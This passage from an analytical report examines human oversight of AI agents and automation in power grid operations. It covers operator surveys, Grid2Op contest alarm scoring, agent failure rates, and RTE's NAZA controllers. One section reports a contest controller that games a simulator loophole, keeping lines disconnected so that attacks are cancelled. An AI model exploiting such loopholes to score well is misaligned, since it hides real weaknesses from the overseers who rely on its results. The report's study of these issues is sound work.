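Surveys reach more people than simulator studies but measure opinions. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports on a questionnaire answered by 15 Nordic operators. The operators considered automation essential for a more volatile grid but worried about reliability, stress and skills. Svensson's 2025 thesis, apparently based on the same answers, gives the details.

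| Statement | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|
| Tools with more automation will become increasingly common | 15 of 15 |
| Such tools will make my tasks more efficient | 12 of 15 |
| My tasks will change as these tools arrive | 11 of 15 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 of 15 |
| My present tools improve my job performance | 6 of 15 |
| I am satisfied with my present tools | 4 of 15 |

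Nine of the 15 were dissatisfied with their present tools. Several complained that tools arrived with bugs, without proper training or without enough attention to users' needs. One operator said the alarm system gave many different events the same priority, which made it hard to know what to react to. If an AI agent sent its veto requests through such a system, much of the time allowed for a veto could pass before anyone noticed the message.

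The pressure to automate comes partly from the electricity market. The Nordic trading and settlement period is shrinking from 60 minutes to 15, so a task done once per period goes from 24 times a day to 96. One balancing operator thought everything would have to be automated, because people couldn't repeat the present manual work every 15 minutes. This is a practical argument for human-on-the-loop oversight of routine balancing, but a weaker one for using it in line switching, where each action can change which failures the grid would survive.

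Another operator wanted fewer manual checks. "We double-check everything," the operator wrote, preferring to calculate once and trust the process. Repeated checks take time that could go to harder problems, but a grid company should find out which ones catch errors before it removes any. At TenneT, comparing the forecast with live measurements revealed the 70 megawatts that nobody had declared.

Some operators foresaw the out-of-the-loop problem without using the term. One asked whether operators would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh" or forget how to work without automation. Another expected that the operator's role would be to take over when automatic systems fail, which would require more training for rare events. A third feared that operators would have to learn "bug fixing" and how algorithms work, and doubted that they wanted to.

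Svensson also interviewed 18 specialists in power production and transmission, nine of whom had worked as operators. One interviewee from a TSO expected decisions to move earlier, to the choice of input data for the algorithms. If so, a company could still require human approval for every switching action, but the most important choices would be made hours earlier, possibly on another shift.

The questionnaire covered tools and automation in general, so it doesn't show what operators think of AI agents specifically. It was distributed through contact persons at the TSOs, some of whom never replied, and nobody knows how many operators received it. Even if the 15 respondents were a random sample, nine optimists among them would be consistent with anywhere from about 32% to 84% of all Nordic operators being optimistic. The respondents' worries are more useful than the percentages, because even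 one operator who has seen a tool fail can identify a real weakness.

### The trial that is missing

AI4REALNET, the European project mentioned earlier, has built much of what a proper trial would need. Its CORDIS report, which covers work up to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures, and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The report includes protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but no results from operators. AI4REALNET (2026) presents AINETUS, a platform that connects an AI assistant and its alarm function to a simulated grid and an operator's screen. According to Enlit World, the platform is open source, so other researchers could use it.

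As of December 2026, AI4REALNET appears not to have published a trial with grid operators. No study from any project seems to compare grid operators approving an agent's actions with grid operators supervising them, or to deliberately mix wrong plans with good ones.

Air traffic control offers a partial model for grid trials. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assess AI agents with the regulator-certified simulator curriculum used for trainee controllers, and involve expert instructors in the evaluation. A grid trial could also use realistic exercises and expert instructors, but it would have to assess the operator as well as the agent, because its purpose is to learn what happens when the agent performs badly enough to fail.

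Such a trial would use control room operators, a simulator of a grid they know, and the same agent throughout. Each operator would work with an approval gate in some sessions and a veto window in others, and half would start with each. They would also solve some problems without the agent, for comparison. The wrong plans could come from weaknesses that the existing studies have exposed.

| Planted fault | What the operator would have to do to catch it |
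|---|---|
| The plan cuts off customers when switching a line would be enough | Recognise a breach of normal practice |
| The plan relieves one line but leaves another exposed to a failure | Run a contingency analysis on the plan |
| The plan assumes that a power station is idle when it is producing 70 megawatts | Compare the forecast with live measurements |
| A familiar plan has one switch changed | Open the substation drawing |

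The researchers would count the wrong actions that reach the grid, the good actions that operators block, and the overloads that nobody resolves in time. Some sessions should include several overloads at once, as in the storm example. At the end, the agent should hand back an unfinished problem without warning, to test whether the operator can take over.

How large would the trial have to be? Take the illustrative rates from the earlier calculation, in which careful operators stopped 70% of wrong actions under approval and 42% under supervision. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each arrangement needs

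(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.42 × 0.58) / (0.70 − 0.42)² ≈ 46 wrong plans.

Twelve operators who each saw four wrong plans per arrangement would provide 48 responses to wrong plans for each arrangement. This figure is rough because one person's responses tend to resemble each other. Detecting a smaller difference between the arrangements would require many more plans. TenneT's eight senior operators would not be enough alone, so several TSOs would probably have to cooperate.

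It is harder to decide how often the agent should be wrong. If only 2% of its plans were faulty, as in the earlier example, researchers would need 2,400 plans to get 48 faulty ones. At six minutes per review, checking them would take 240 hours for each arrangement. If one plan in five were faulty, 24 hours would be enough, or two hours per operator. But such frequent faults would make operators more alert and make oversight look more effective than it is.

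Researchers could reduce this bias by giving operators a long run of good plans before the first bad one and reporting the responses to that first bad plan separately. Twelve operators would then provide only six such responses for each arrangement, too few for a reliable comparison. A grid company could collect more over several years by including one faulty plan in each operator's regular simulator training, without announcing which session will contain it.

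## What simulations of agents that ask for help show

Nobody can watch an agent closely for a whole shift, so many designs have the agent call the operator when it can't handle a situation. Human-on-the-loop oversight then depends on the agent calling in time. Researchers can test this in a simulator without risking a real grid, and they have done so in public contests since 2021.

### The simulator and the trust contest

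Most of this work uses Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator from RTE. It advances in five-minute steps, so a week takes 2,016 steps. At each step the agent may reconfigure a substation, switch a line, change generation or do nothing. It can simulate an action before taking it. If a line stays above its limit for three steps in a row, the simulator disconnects it. The run ends early if any customer loses supply or the power-flow calculation has no solution.

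RTE uses Grid2Op for a series of contests called "Learning to run a power network", in which developers submit agents to run the grid in scenarios the agents have never seen. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 edition, which attracted 100 participants and used about a third of a standard 118-substation test grid. A simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours, and favoured heavily loaded lines.

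When the agent had low confidence in its own actions, it also had to raise an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a failure, to give an operator time for a proper study. Alarms counted only if they came between 10 and 60 minutes ahead. These limits roughly match the National Research Council's estimate for an unfamiliar problem.

### The attention budget, step by step

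An agent could catch every failure by raising an alarm at every step, so the contest limits alarms with an "attention budget" that stands for the operator's available attention. The budget can't exceed 3. An alarm costs 1, and the agent can't raise one if it has less than that. In each step without an alarm, the budget grows by a small amount:

- after an alarm: new budget = old budget − 1
- otherwise: new budget = old budget + 1.5/288, up to 3

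A day has 288 steps, so an agent needs 16 hours to regain one alarm. Suppose an agent starts a stormy morning with a full alarm budget.

| Time | What happens | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Alarm | 2.00 |
| 10:30 | Alarm | 1.03 |
| 11:00 | Alarm | 0.05 |
| 11:45 | The agent finds no remedy for an overload but can't afford an alarm | 0.10 |
| 12:10 | The grid fails | |

An agent that completes the week gets 100 points for its alarms, however many it raised. One that fails without a valid alarm gets −200. If it fails after a valid alarm, its score is

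100 × (1 − (*d*/25)²) × *F*,

where *d* is the number of minutes by which the alarm missed the ideal time. *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. (The article prints the formula without the square, but RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* includes it, and only the squared version reproduces the article's published scores.)

In the example, the last alarm came 70 minutes before the failure, which is too early, so the agent gets −200. Had it saved that alarm until 11:45, it would have given 25 minutes' warning and missed the ideal by 10:

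100 × (1 − (10/25)²) = 84 points,

or 56 with the wrong area. Alarms made up 30% of the final score and operating costs the other 70%.

### What the best entries achieved

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. With so few failures, the winner's true warning rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

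The winner used a neural network to predict how actions would affect line loads, and searched for sequences of up to four actions. It raised an alarm only if no sequence cleared the overload. The runner-up used rules about overloads and disconnected lines, and a learned model of when an alarm was appropriate. It used up its budget faster and was unable to raise an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

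Both agents did badly at identifying where the problem was. The published scores imply that only one of their nine valid alarms earned full credit for location. An operator who trusted the others might have started by studying the wrong part of the grid. Some of the good timing was also luck. In two scenarios, the agents' last alarms came at about the right moment because they had no budget left to send another.

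The scores understate the problem of false alarms. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or about 83 over the roughly 132 days it kept the grid running, and gave valid warnings of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have marked real danger that the agent then escaped. Still, an operator who stopped other work for each alarm would usually have found that the agent managed without help.

Most of the missed failures followed a sudden attack on a high-voltage line. In one scenario, both agents called for help ten minutes before the grid failed, which was too late to count. Although an agent can't predict a random outage, it can work out beforehand which outages would cause the grid to fail under its control.

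### From alarms to alerts

The 2023 contest changed the task accordingly. Agents now ran the full grid of 118 substations and had to flag the specific lines whose loss in the next hour they didn't expect to handle. This resembles the N-1 question that operators already ask, but it concerns what the agent can cope with after the failure. A baseline agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each listed line and raises alerts for the worst cases.

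The new scoring penalises false alerts directly. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* assesses each attack over the following hour and gives these default rewards:

| | Agent survives the hour | Grid fails within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before the attack | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

If the agent expects to fail with probability *p* when a line goes out, an alert earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average and silence earns (1 − *p*) − 10*p*. The alert is worth more when

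3*p* − 1 > 1 − 11*p*, or *p* > 1/7.

An agent that followed this rule perfectly would therefore raise an alert whenever it estimated its chance of failing at more than about 14%. The contest's designers have in effect decided how many false alerts an operator should accept to avoid one missed failure. A grid company would have to choose its own ratio, and might want a different one at night, with one operator on the desk, than during the day.

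Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by an optimisation company that entered the contest, reports alert scores of 61.13 for its own agent and 48.97 and 46.55 for its two nearest rivals. Their scores for running the grid were much closer, at 61.52, 61.93 and 59.44 in the same order. An agent's skill at running the grid is thus a poor guide to how well it warns of failures. However, the scores can't be converted into the share of failures that came with a warning, which an operator would want to know.

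### How often agents fail, and what makes them fail

Agents have improved a good deal since 2021 but still fail too often to run a grid alone. The newest results come from a 2026 contest linked to AI4REALNET, which used a version of the 2023 grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller with no learned decision rule, which generates candidate actions by optimisation and simulates them before choosing.

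| Agent | Grid | Runs completed | Line outages caused by an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two best entries, 2021 | About a third of the 118-substation grid | 16 of 24 weeks each | About one a day |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues, final test | 118 substations | 189 of 208 weeks | Mostly avoided through a loophole |
| The same controller, own tests | 118 substations | 706 of 764 weeks | 62 in total |
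| The same, without opening lines to use the loophole | 118 substations | 679 of 764 weeks | 2,378 in total |
| No action at all | 118 substations | 152 of 764 weeks | 1,226 in total |

The loophole is a rule that cancels an attack in a region if one of the lines that can be attacked there is already out of service. The controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region, which prevents nearly all the attacks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a real attacker could choose another line and exploit the lost redundancy. When the controller left those lines connected, it faced about three outages a week and failed in 11% of weeks. That failure rate is probably the fairest measure of how it handles unexpected outages.

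Failures also have causes other than surprise attacks. When the researchers switched off the part of the controller that prepares for announced outages, it completed 689 weeks instead of 706. In 51 of the full controller's 58 failures, the simulator could not continue, for example because the power flow had no solution. In the other seven, the generators couldn't meet the required changes within their limits.

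Bad measurements also cause problems. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* tested an agent on a grid with 14 substations while other software disturbed the values it received. At a disturbance setting of 20%, the agent survived about 95% as long as it did with clean data. It was particularly vulnerable to disturbed values for power lines and for the demand at one substation. Beyond this seemingly modest loss, an agent with false data may also misjudge its own confidence. The faulty forecast at TenneT, for example, would have given an agent no reason to ask for help.

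*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that agents trained on one grid frequently fail on others. This matters even to a company with only one grid, because maintenance and new lines keep changing the grid's layout.

### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

An agent's alarm can work only if the agent can compute something that distinguishes the situations it will survive from those it won't. Marot and colleagues tested two simple warning rules on 24 month-long scenarios. One raised an alarm when a line was disconnected and another was overloaded. A stronger version also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack. They paired both rules with an agent that never acted and with an expert system that searched for remedies. Neither agent completed any scenario, so each had 24 failures to warn about.

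| | Failures with a valid alarm, simple rule | With simulated line losses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that never acts | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Agent that searches for remedies | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The passive agent's failures were easier to predict. If it does nothing about an overload while a line is out, the grid will probably collapse. The active agent clears many such overloads, so the same warning sign often leads to a false alarm and wastes the budget. Its remaining failures are the complicated ones. Improving an agent can therefore make its remaining failures harder to predict, which is a problem for any plan to rely on alarms once agents become good.

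The 2026 results support the same conclusion. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models to predict whether the grid would survive the 40 to 200 steps (roughly 3 to 17 hours) after an outage, and used such predictions to rank possible actions. Given one action that led to survival and one that didn't, two types of model ranked them correctly only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study tested choosing actions rather than raising alarms, and other models might do better. But an agent that can barely tell which of its actions will lead to survival has a weak basis for telling the operator that the grid is under control.

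A more promising finding from the same tests concerns runs that ended because generators couldn't meet the required changes. In those runs, the highest line load at the end did not reveal the problem, but the generators had less room left to reduce output than in successful runs (a median of 79 megawatts against 151). Few runs ended this way, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that an alarm should track the remedies still available as well as the overloads on the screen.

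Some agents already detect situations in which they should ask for help, but don't ask. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that becomes active when a line exceeds 90% of its limit. It simulates its preferred actions in order of preference and carries out the first that brings the highest line load below 90%. If none does, it takes no action. In a control room, that would be an obvious time to hand the problem back to the operator.

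### Handback triggered by uncertainty

A more general approach is for the agent to estimate how uncertain its predictions are and hand back the task when the uncertainty is too large. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, AI4REALNET had worked on two such methods by September 2025. Evidential networks are neural networks that estimate how much evidence supports a prediction. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. The project also worked on adjustable autonomy, but the report gives no figures for how often agents using any of these methods correctly handed back a task.

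An invented example shows how conformal prediction could trigger one. An agent predicts that its plan will bring the highest line load down to 94%. In 90% of earlier test cases, the true load was at most 8 points above the prediction. The upper bound is then

94% + 8% = 102%,

which is over the limit, so the agent hands the decision to the operator even though its best estimate looks safe.

The weakness is that the 90% holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose one day in ten is stormy. The margin could be large enough on 94.4% of calm days and on only half of the stormy ones, and still be right 90% of the time overall:

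0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 90%.

Operators need the warning most on stormy days. A company could calibrate the margin separately for storms, but it would have far fewer cases to work with, and none for a new kind of storm.

### Policies an operator can read

Another approach is to make the agent simple enough for people to find its weaknesses before it goes into service. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to run the 14-substation grid, then trained a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. This one had 100 possible endings, each reached after at most 18 questions.

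The tree completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the network it imitated and 3 for doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the tree did better partly because the network was only half trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the tree always chose the same action in the same situation.

An engineer can learn a lot from reading the tree. Its first question is which of a substation's two busbars (the conductors that join its lines) a certain element is connected to. One ending, which covers nearly 90% of the stressed situations in the data, always leads to the same reconfiguration of a single substation. The network relied mainly on line loads, but the tree relies mainly on how the grid is connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge the risk of situations where the connections are familiar but the loads are not.

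The tree chose the network's preferred action in only 78% of test situations. An audit of the tree therefore reveals little about the network and is useful only if the tree runs the grid. Being readable also didn't make the tree safe, since it failed in 41 runs and, in one that it completed, briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. A tree also outputs an action in every situation, including ones it was never trained for, so it would still need a separate check to determine when to call the operator.

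### Language-model agents that stop for validation

Agents built on large language models raise the same problem in planning work. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, by two RTE researchers, describes agents that set up and run grid simulations at a user's request. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, and a human expert validates the plan before other agents carry it out. The agents return to the expert when the study enters a new round of actions.

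These stops come at fixed points in the work, so, unlike alarms, they don't depend on an agent noticing its own mistake. But the expert also has to check all the steps that are correct, which encourages automation bias.

A full study can produce more results than a language model can take in, so RTE's software filters and condenses them first. An expert who reads only the final summary can't tell what the filter removed. The detailed results are still available, and the software can export the study as a script, but a busy person may not check either.

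In preliminary tests, an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on RTE's full-size grids. The researchers had not yet measured how often such agents fail or how often experts catch the failures.

### An operator made of two lines of arithmetic

None of these simulations includes a person who responds when the agent asks for help. In the trust contest, the two budget rules above are the whole model of the operator. Attention refills at the same rate day and night, and an alarm uses the same amount of it whether the operator is idle or on the phone about another fault. Nobody takes over after a valid alarm, so the grid still fails when it would have without one.

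The effect of a call on the grid therefore remains unknown. The contest winner failed in 8 of 24 weeks and gave a valid warning in 5 of them. If *r* is the share of warned failures that an operator would have prevented, the number of failed weeks becomes

8 − 5*r*.

A perfect operator would cut the failures from 8 to 3. One who rescued the grid half the time would leave 5.5, and one who always understood the problem too late would leave all 8. The contest measured the 8 failures and the 5 that a perfect operator would prevent, but not *r*, the share of those 5 that a real operator would prevent. The calculation also ignores the harm an operator might do by stepping in after a false alarm, when the agent didn't need help.

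*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) has the same gap. It uses human-guided corrections to train a controller for local electricity networks, but switches them off for the evaluation. The results show that the corrections helped train the controller, but they don't show that a person can correct it during operation.

The 2026 contest measures even less of the exchange between agent and operator. Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe a score that combines operating cost with the use of renewable energy and includes nothing for alarms or alerts, so developers who want to win have no reason to work on getting agents to ask for help.

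Researchers could estimate *r* with an existing simulator, Grid2Op. They could use it to recreate the state of the grid at each of the winner's alarms and give operators those situations with the same number of minutes left. They would need to include false alarms at their true rate, about 16 for every useful one, because an operator who knows that every alarm is real will respond better than one who has already answered a dozen false alarms.

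## What deployed systems show

Control rooms already use both kinds of oversight. Operators make most line-switching decisions themselves, even at TenneT, where GridOptions proposes plans but carries out none. Software balances supply and demand from second to second without operator approval, and in parts of France it also clears local overloads automatically while operators supervise. These automatic controllers are conventional automation, not AI agents, but they are useful evidence because they run in live grid operations.

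### Automatic generation control

Automatic generation control is software that adjusts power stations to bring frequency back to its nominal value over a few minutes. A Université de Liège lecture on control centres (2000) lists it among the critical real-time functions, which run every few seconds. Security analysis runs every few minutes.

In each cycle the software calculates the "area control error", which shows whether a region is producing too much or too little. In simplified form:

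error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *K* × (actual frequency − nominal frequency),

where *K*, in megawatts per hertz, is the response expected from the region when frequency changes. Suppose exports are 60 megawatts below schedule, frequency is 0.02 hertz too low, and *K* is 1,000:

−60 + 1,000 × (−0.02) = −80 megawatts.

The region is producing 80 megawatts too little. The software divides the increase among the participating power stations, signals them, and measures again a few seconds later.

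Automatic control can move only the stations that take part, within the range they have made available, and it can't switch a line. Operators watch the error and the remaining reserve, and they can take a station out of the scheme or suspend automatic control altogether. They could not approve each correction, because a four-second cycle repeats 7,200 times in an eight-hour shift.

Supervision works fairly well here because each correction is small, the next cycle can undo it, and operators can judge the result from one number. An agent that reconfigures substations is much harder to supervise because no single number shows which failures the grid would still survive.

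Even this simple controller depends on accurate measurements. If a meter reports exports as 100 megawatts lower than they are, the software will raise production by an unneeded 100 megawatts. The error on the screen will then return to zero, so an operator who watches only that number will see nothing wrong.

### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme responds to a foreseen type of failure with an action that engineers chose in advance. The Bonneville scheme, for example, disconnects hydropower. Operators can influence such a scheme only before a failure, through its settings and, in some cases, by arming it, which means making it ready to act. Other schemes arm themselves when a measurement crosses a threshold.

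RTE has several automatic defences against voltage collapse. One blocks tap changers, the devices in transformers that keep customers' voltage steady. When the grid's voltage falls, tap changers normally compensate, but this draws more current and lowers the grid's voltage further. RTE installed the blocking system nationwide after an incident in January 1987. Two newer schemes, in the west and the north, cut off just enough customers to stop a collapse from spreading.

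RTE's safety report for 2024, *Bilan sûreté 2024* (2025), says that voltages crossed the tap-changer blocking thresholds seven times that year, with no risk of collapse. The schemes that cut off customers did not reach their thresholds. The French original says these schemes last armed in March 2020, while the English version says they were last "activated" then. An armed scheme is ready to cut off customers, while an activated one may already have done so. Operators who started after March 2020 have never seen either scheme arm during a shift, so they can only have learned about it from training.

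Uruguay's national grid company has six schemes that work independently and sometimes at the same time. Balasubramanian, Syed and Raghupathula, engineers at the supplier Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, explain that operator-defined settings determine how much demand to disconnect and which zones to disconnect first. People therefore decide long before a fault who will lose power.

Nobody can stop these schemes in time, so North American rules concentrate on reviewing them beforehand. *PRC-012-2* (Régie de l'énergie, 2020), the French text of a reliability standard as published by Quebec's energy regulator, requires the owner to submit a scheme to the reliability coordinator before putting it into service, changing how it works, or retiring it. A similar rule for AI agents would raise the same question as the EU's AI Act, which is whether retraining counts as a change. If it did, an agent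 retrained every month would need twelve reviews a year.

### NAZA, a controller for about ten substations

RTE's NAZA (French for "new adaptive zone controllers") is the deployed system closest to an autonomous agent for congestion. Each controller manages a zone of the 63 and 90 kilovolt network, where many wind and solar farms connect. When a line in the zone overloads, the controller curtails, or reduces, the farms' output.

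*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes a closed-loop controller for a zone of about ten substations, based on model predictive control. The controller uses equations to predict how the zone will respond to different orders, picks the best ones, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. NAZA is an optimiser, not a learned model, because its behaviour comes from equations and limits that engineers wrote.

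In a review of its contract with the French state, RTE (2025) counts 8 controllers in service at the end of 2023, after a trial phase, and 18 a year later. CRE, the French energy regulator, counts only 15 at the end of 2024, up from 3 two years earlier, in *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025). CRE has set targets of 10 new controllers a year in 2025 and 2026, and 15 a year in 2027 and 2028. If RTE meets them, its own count of 18 will rise to about 38 by the end of 2026 and 68 by the end of 2028.

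### Why RTE lets it act alone

RTE no longer builds its grid to carry all wind and solar output at all times. In its 2025 network plan, RTE explains that it makes some lines smaller or postpones them, curtails output when the grid overloads, and compensates the producers. CRE reports RTE's estimate that this approach made room for 18 gigawatts between 2021 and 2024 and saved about €1.8 billion of investment, at a curtailment cost of about €15 million a year.

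How much output is lost depends on when the curtailment happens. Suppose that on a windy afternoon a zone produces 20 megawatts more than it could carry if one line failed. If nobody can react quickly enough after a failure, the operator has to curtail beforehand. Over six hours, this costs

20 × 6 = 120 megawatt-hours,

whether or not the line fails. A fast controller can wait. If nothing fails, it curtails nothing, and if the line fails two hours before the wind drops, it curtails 40 megawatt-hours. In exchange, the zone now depends on the controller and its communications working within seconds of a failure.

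The national figures don't yet show how large the benefit is. Curtailment due to limited grid capacity rose from about 230 gigawatt-hours in 2023 to about 375 in 2024 (0.55% of onshore wind and solar output), while the number of NAZA controllers more than doubled. RTE attributes the increase to newly connected wind and solar farms and to areas where staff still curtail output manually as a precaution. That is plausible, but a national total can't separate these causes from NAZA's effect. Comparing the same zones before and after installation, adjusted for weather and new connections, would be much more informative.

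### Fifteen seconds to decide

Straub, Olaru and colleagues (2018), in *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment*, describe a research controller of this type, developed with RTE and tested only in simulation. It predicts the flow on each line with a simple equation:

new flow = measured flow + factor × change in production.

The factor is the share of a site's output that travels over the line. Suppose a failure leaves a line carrying 115 megawatts against a limit of 100, and a wind farm has a factor of 0.8. To remove the overload, the farm has to reduce its output by

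15 / 0.8 ≈ 19 megawatts.

Straub and colleagues report that the policies in use at the time curtailed half or all of the generation, which would be 30 or 60 megawatts for a 60-megawatt farm. The optimiser can also share the reduction among several farms or charge a battery, and engineers can set its costs so that charging the battery takes priority.

As an example of the short overload that a line can bear after an incident, Straub and colleagues give 15 megawatts for one minute. They estimate that a curtailment order takes 45 seconds to have an effect, so the last time to decide is

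60 − 45 = 15 seconds

after the failure. An operator would barely have time to read the alarm. With an approval gate, the line would probably disconnect before the reduction took effect, and a veto window of a few seconds would give the operator no real chance to judge the order. By relying on curtailment after a failure, RTE has in effect already chosen human-on-the-loop oversight for these cases.

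The simulated controller recalculated every two seconds. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, which sets out RTE's plans for three battery zones in 2020, gives an interval of five seconds. RTE does not appear to have published the cycle time of the NAZA controllers now in service, but either interval would allow several cycles within the 15 seconds.

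Another simulation, *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018), also measures line temperature. Heat sets the limit for most overloads, because a hot line expands and sags towards the ground. The simulated zone, in western France, had one battery and two sites where the controller could curtail production.

*Projects for Digital Flexibilities to Optimize the Existing and Future Physical Infrastructure* (Ogasawara, Ohno and colleagues, 2026) reports that RTE has since tested congestion management with storage inside NAZA, as part of its Ringo battery trial. It also describes Connect & Manage, a Japanese system that automatically curtails renewable output for similar reasons.

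### What is left for the operator

Parisot's presentation divides control of the grid into three layers.

| Layer | Timescale | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Central control room | Days to minutes | Set-points, coordination and preventive action, using forecasts for the whole grid |
| NAZA | Seconds | Corrective action in one area, following the set-points |
| Substation protection | Milliseconds | Last-resort protection of people and equipment |

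The operator works in the top layer. In RTE's plan for the battery zones, the local controller had no forecast and couldn't take preventive action. A higher-level scheduler was to run the N-1 analysis, discharge the battery before expected congestion, and calculate how much of its capacity other services could use. If a battery is full when a line fails, the cause may therefore be a decision made hours earlier, which the local controller can't correct.

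The arrangement resembles the "autonomous primitives" that operators direct in the AI4REALNET framework. It can also make a weakened zone look nearly normal to an operator who sees only line loads. Once the controller has curtailed 19 megawatts, the line is back at its limit of 100 megawatts and the display shows no overload, even though the zone has lost a line and the controller has used some of the available remedies. The display should therefore also show what the controller has done and how much output it could still curtail.

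RTE has built a control room display for NAZA but does not appear to have published what the display shows or how an operator overrides the controller. With only 15 seconds available, an operator could hardly veto individual orders. The operator could more realistically change the limits beforehand, switch off the controller for one zone, or restore a farm's output afterwards. Switching off the controller would force the operator to curtail preventively again.

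In some areas, the output a controller can curtail is no longer enough to clear congestion. CRE reports that solar capacity on low-voltage networks, most of which grid companies can't yet control remotely, grew from 5.5 gigawatts in 2021 to 11.5 in 2024. Even a controller that works perfectly can't solve this, and an operator who takes over from it would have no more remedies. The operator needs to know about the shortfall hours ahead, while there is still time to rearrange the grid.

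Two automatic systems may also try to curtail the same wind farm. Enedis, France's main distribution company, has a separate project called Reflex that can curtail renewable output. CRE set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for making the two systems compatible. Without coordination, both might cut the farm's output in response to the same overload, and the operator would have to work out why it had lost twice as much as necessary.

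### When communications or the model fail

The French zone controllers use the grid's existing remote-control network to collect measurements and send orders. Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun (2026) describe how RTE studied whether that network is suitable and whether another design would be more resilient, in *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems*. They connected simulators of the electrical grid, the communications and the controller, then tested them together under communication faults. This can reveal problems that a purely electrical simulation would miss, such as an order that arrives too late.

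It isn't publicly clear how a deployed NAZA controller behaves when it loses its connection. If the link fails just after a line does, no curtailment order will reach the wind farms, and the overload may cascade. If the link fails while the grid is running normally, nothing happens at first, but the zone has lost the protection that made it safe to wait for a fault before curtailing. The operator therefore needs an alarm immediately, even though every line is within its limits. Operators then have to go back to preventive curtailment, so they need to retain that skill.

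The controller's equations can also be wrong. Suppose the true factor in the earlier example is 0.6 instead of 0.8, because someone has reconfigured a substation outside the zone. The 19-megawatt reduction then relieves the line by only

19 × 0.6 ≈ 11 megawatts,

and leaves an overload of about 4 megawatts. Even if the controller sent its first order at once, the shortfall would show up in the measurements only after 45 seconds. A second curtailment would take effect after 90 seconds, half a minute too late, unless the line can bear the smaller overload for longer. A battery, which responds in about one second, could make up the difference. Closed-loop control therefore corrects its own errors only as fast as its remedies work.

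This kind of controller can show engineers how far its best plan falls short, which is an advantage over many learned agents. When no available combination of orders can keep a line within its limit, Straub and colleagues let the calculation exceed the limit at a high penalty, and the size of the excess measures the shortfall. They introduced this to keep the problem solvable, but a grid company could also use it to alert the operator. In the simulations of learned agents, by contrast, some models could barely predict which of two actions would save the grid.

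However, the signal is only as reliable as the equations. In the example with the wrong factor, the controller would predict that 19 megawatts is enough, so it would not call for help. Comparing predicted with measured flows after each order would help expose such errors, and engineers could correct the factor before the next failure.

Public fault statistics are too broad to show how often any of this happens. RTE recorded 23 safety-related events involving control tools or communications in 2024, compared with about ten a year since 2021. Nine of the 23 concerned changes to the tools used for grid studies, and RTE also completed its move to a new SCADA system that year. The total covers RTE's control tools in general, so it isn't a failure rate for NAZA.

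Suppose, for illustration, that all 18 controllers ran for a full year without a serious failure. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about

3 / 18 ≈ 0.17 failures per controller per year,

or one every six years for each controller. With 68 controllers, a year without failures would lower the limit to about one every 23 years. The expansion of NAZA could therefore produce valuable evidence on reliability, provided that RTE publishes the failures as well as the number of controllers.

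### AI tools that advise

The AI tools in everyday use at grid companies mostly give advice, often on matters outside the control room. CRE describes several at Enedis. RAPTOR identifies the power lines that most urgently need replacing. CARTOLINE uses smart meter data to detect likely faults on low-voltage networks, and a version for medium-voltage lines is in use in 25 regional divisions. A wrong answer might waste an inspection or leave a worn cable in place, but the tools don't change power flows themselves.

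In North America, grid companies have started with office-like tasks. In July 2025, the California grid company CAISO announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI tool from the software company OATI, to help staff work through reports of equipment outages. These reports are a useful starting point because they contain a lot of free text. The tool can still affect operations, since an operator who relies on a summary may fail to plan for an outage it omits. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the eastern United States, announced work with Google in April 2025 on processing requests to connect new power stations. That is planning work, so it offers little evidence about operators on shift.

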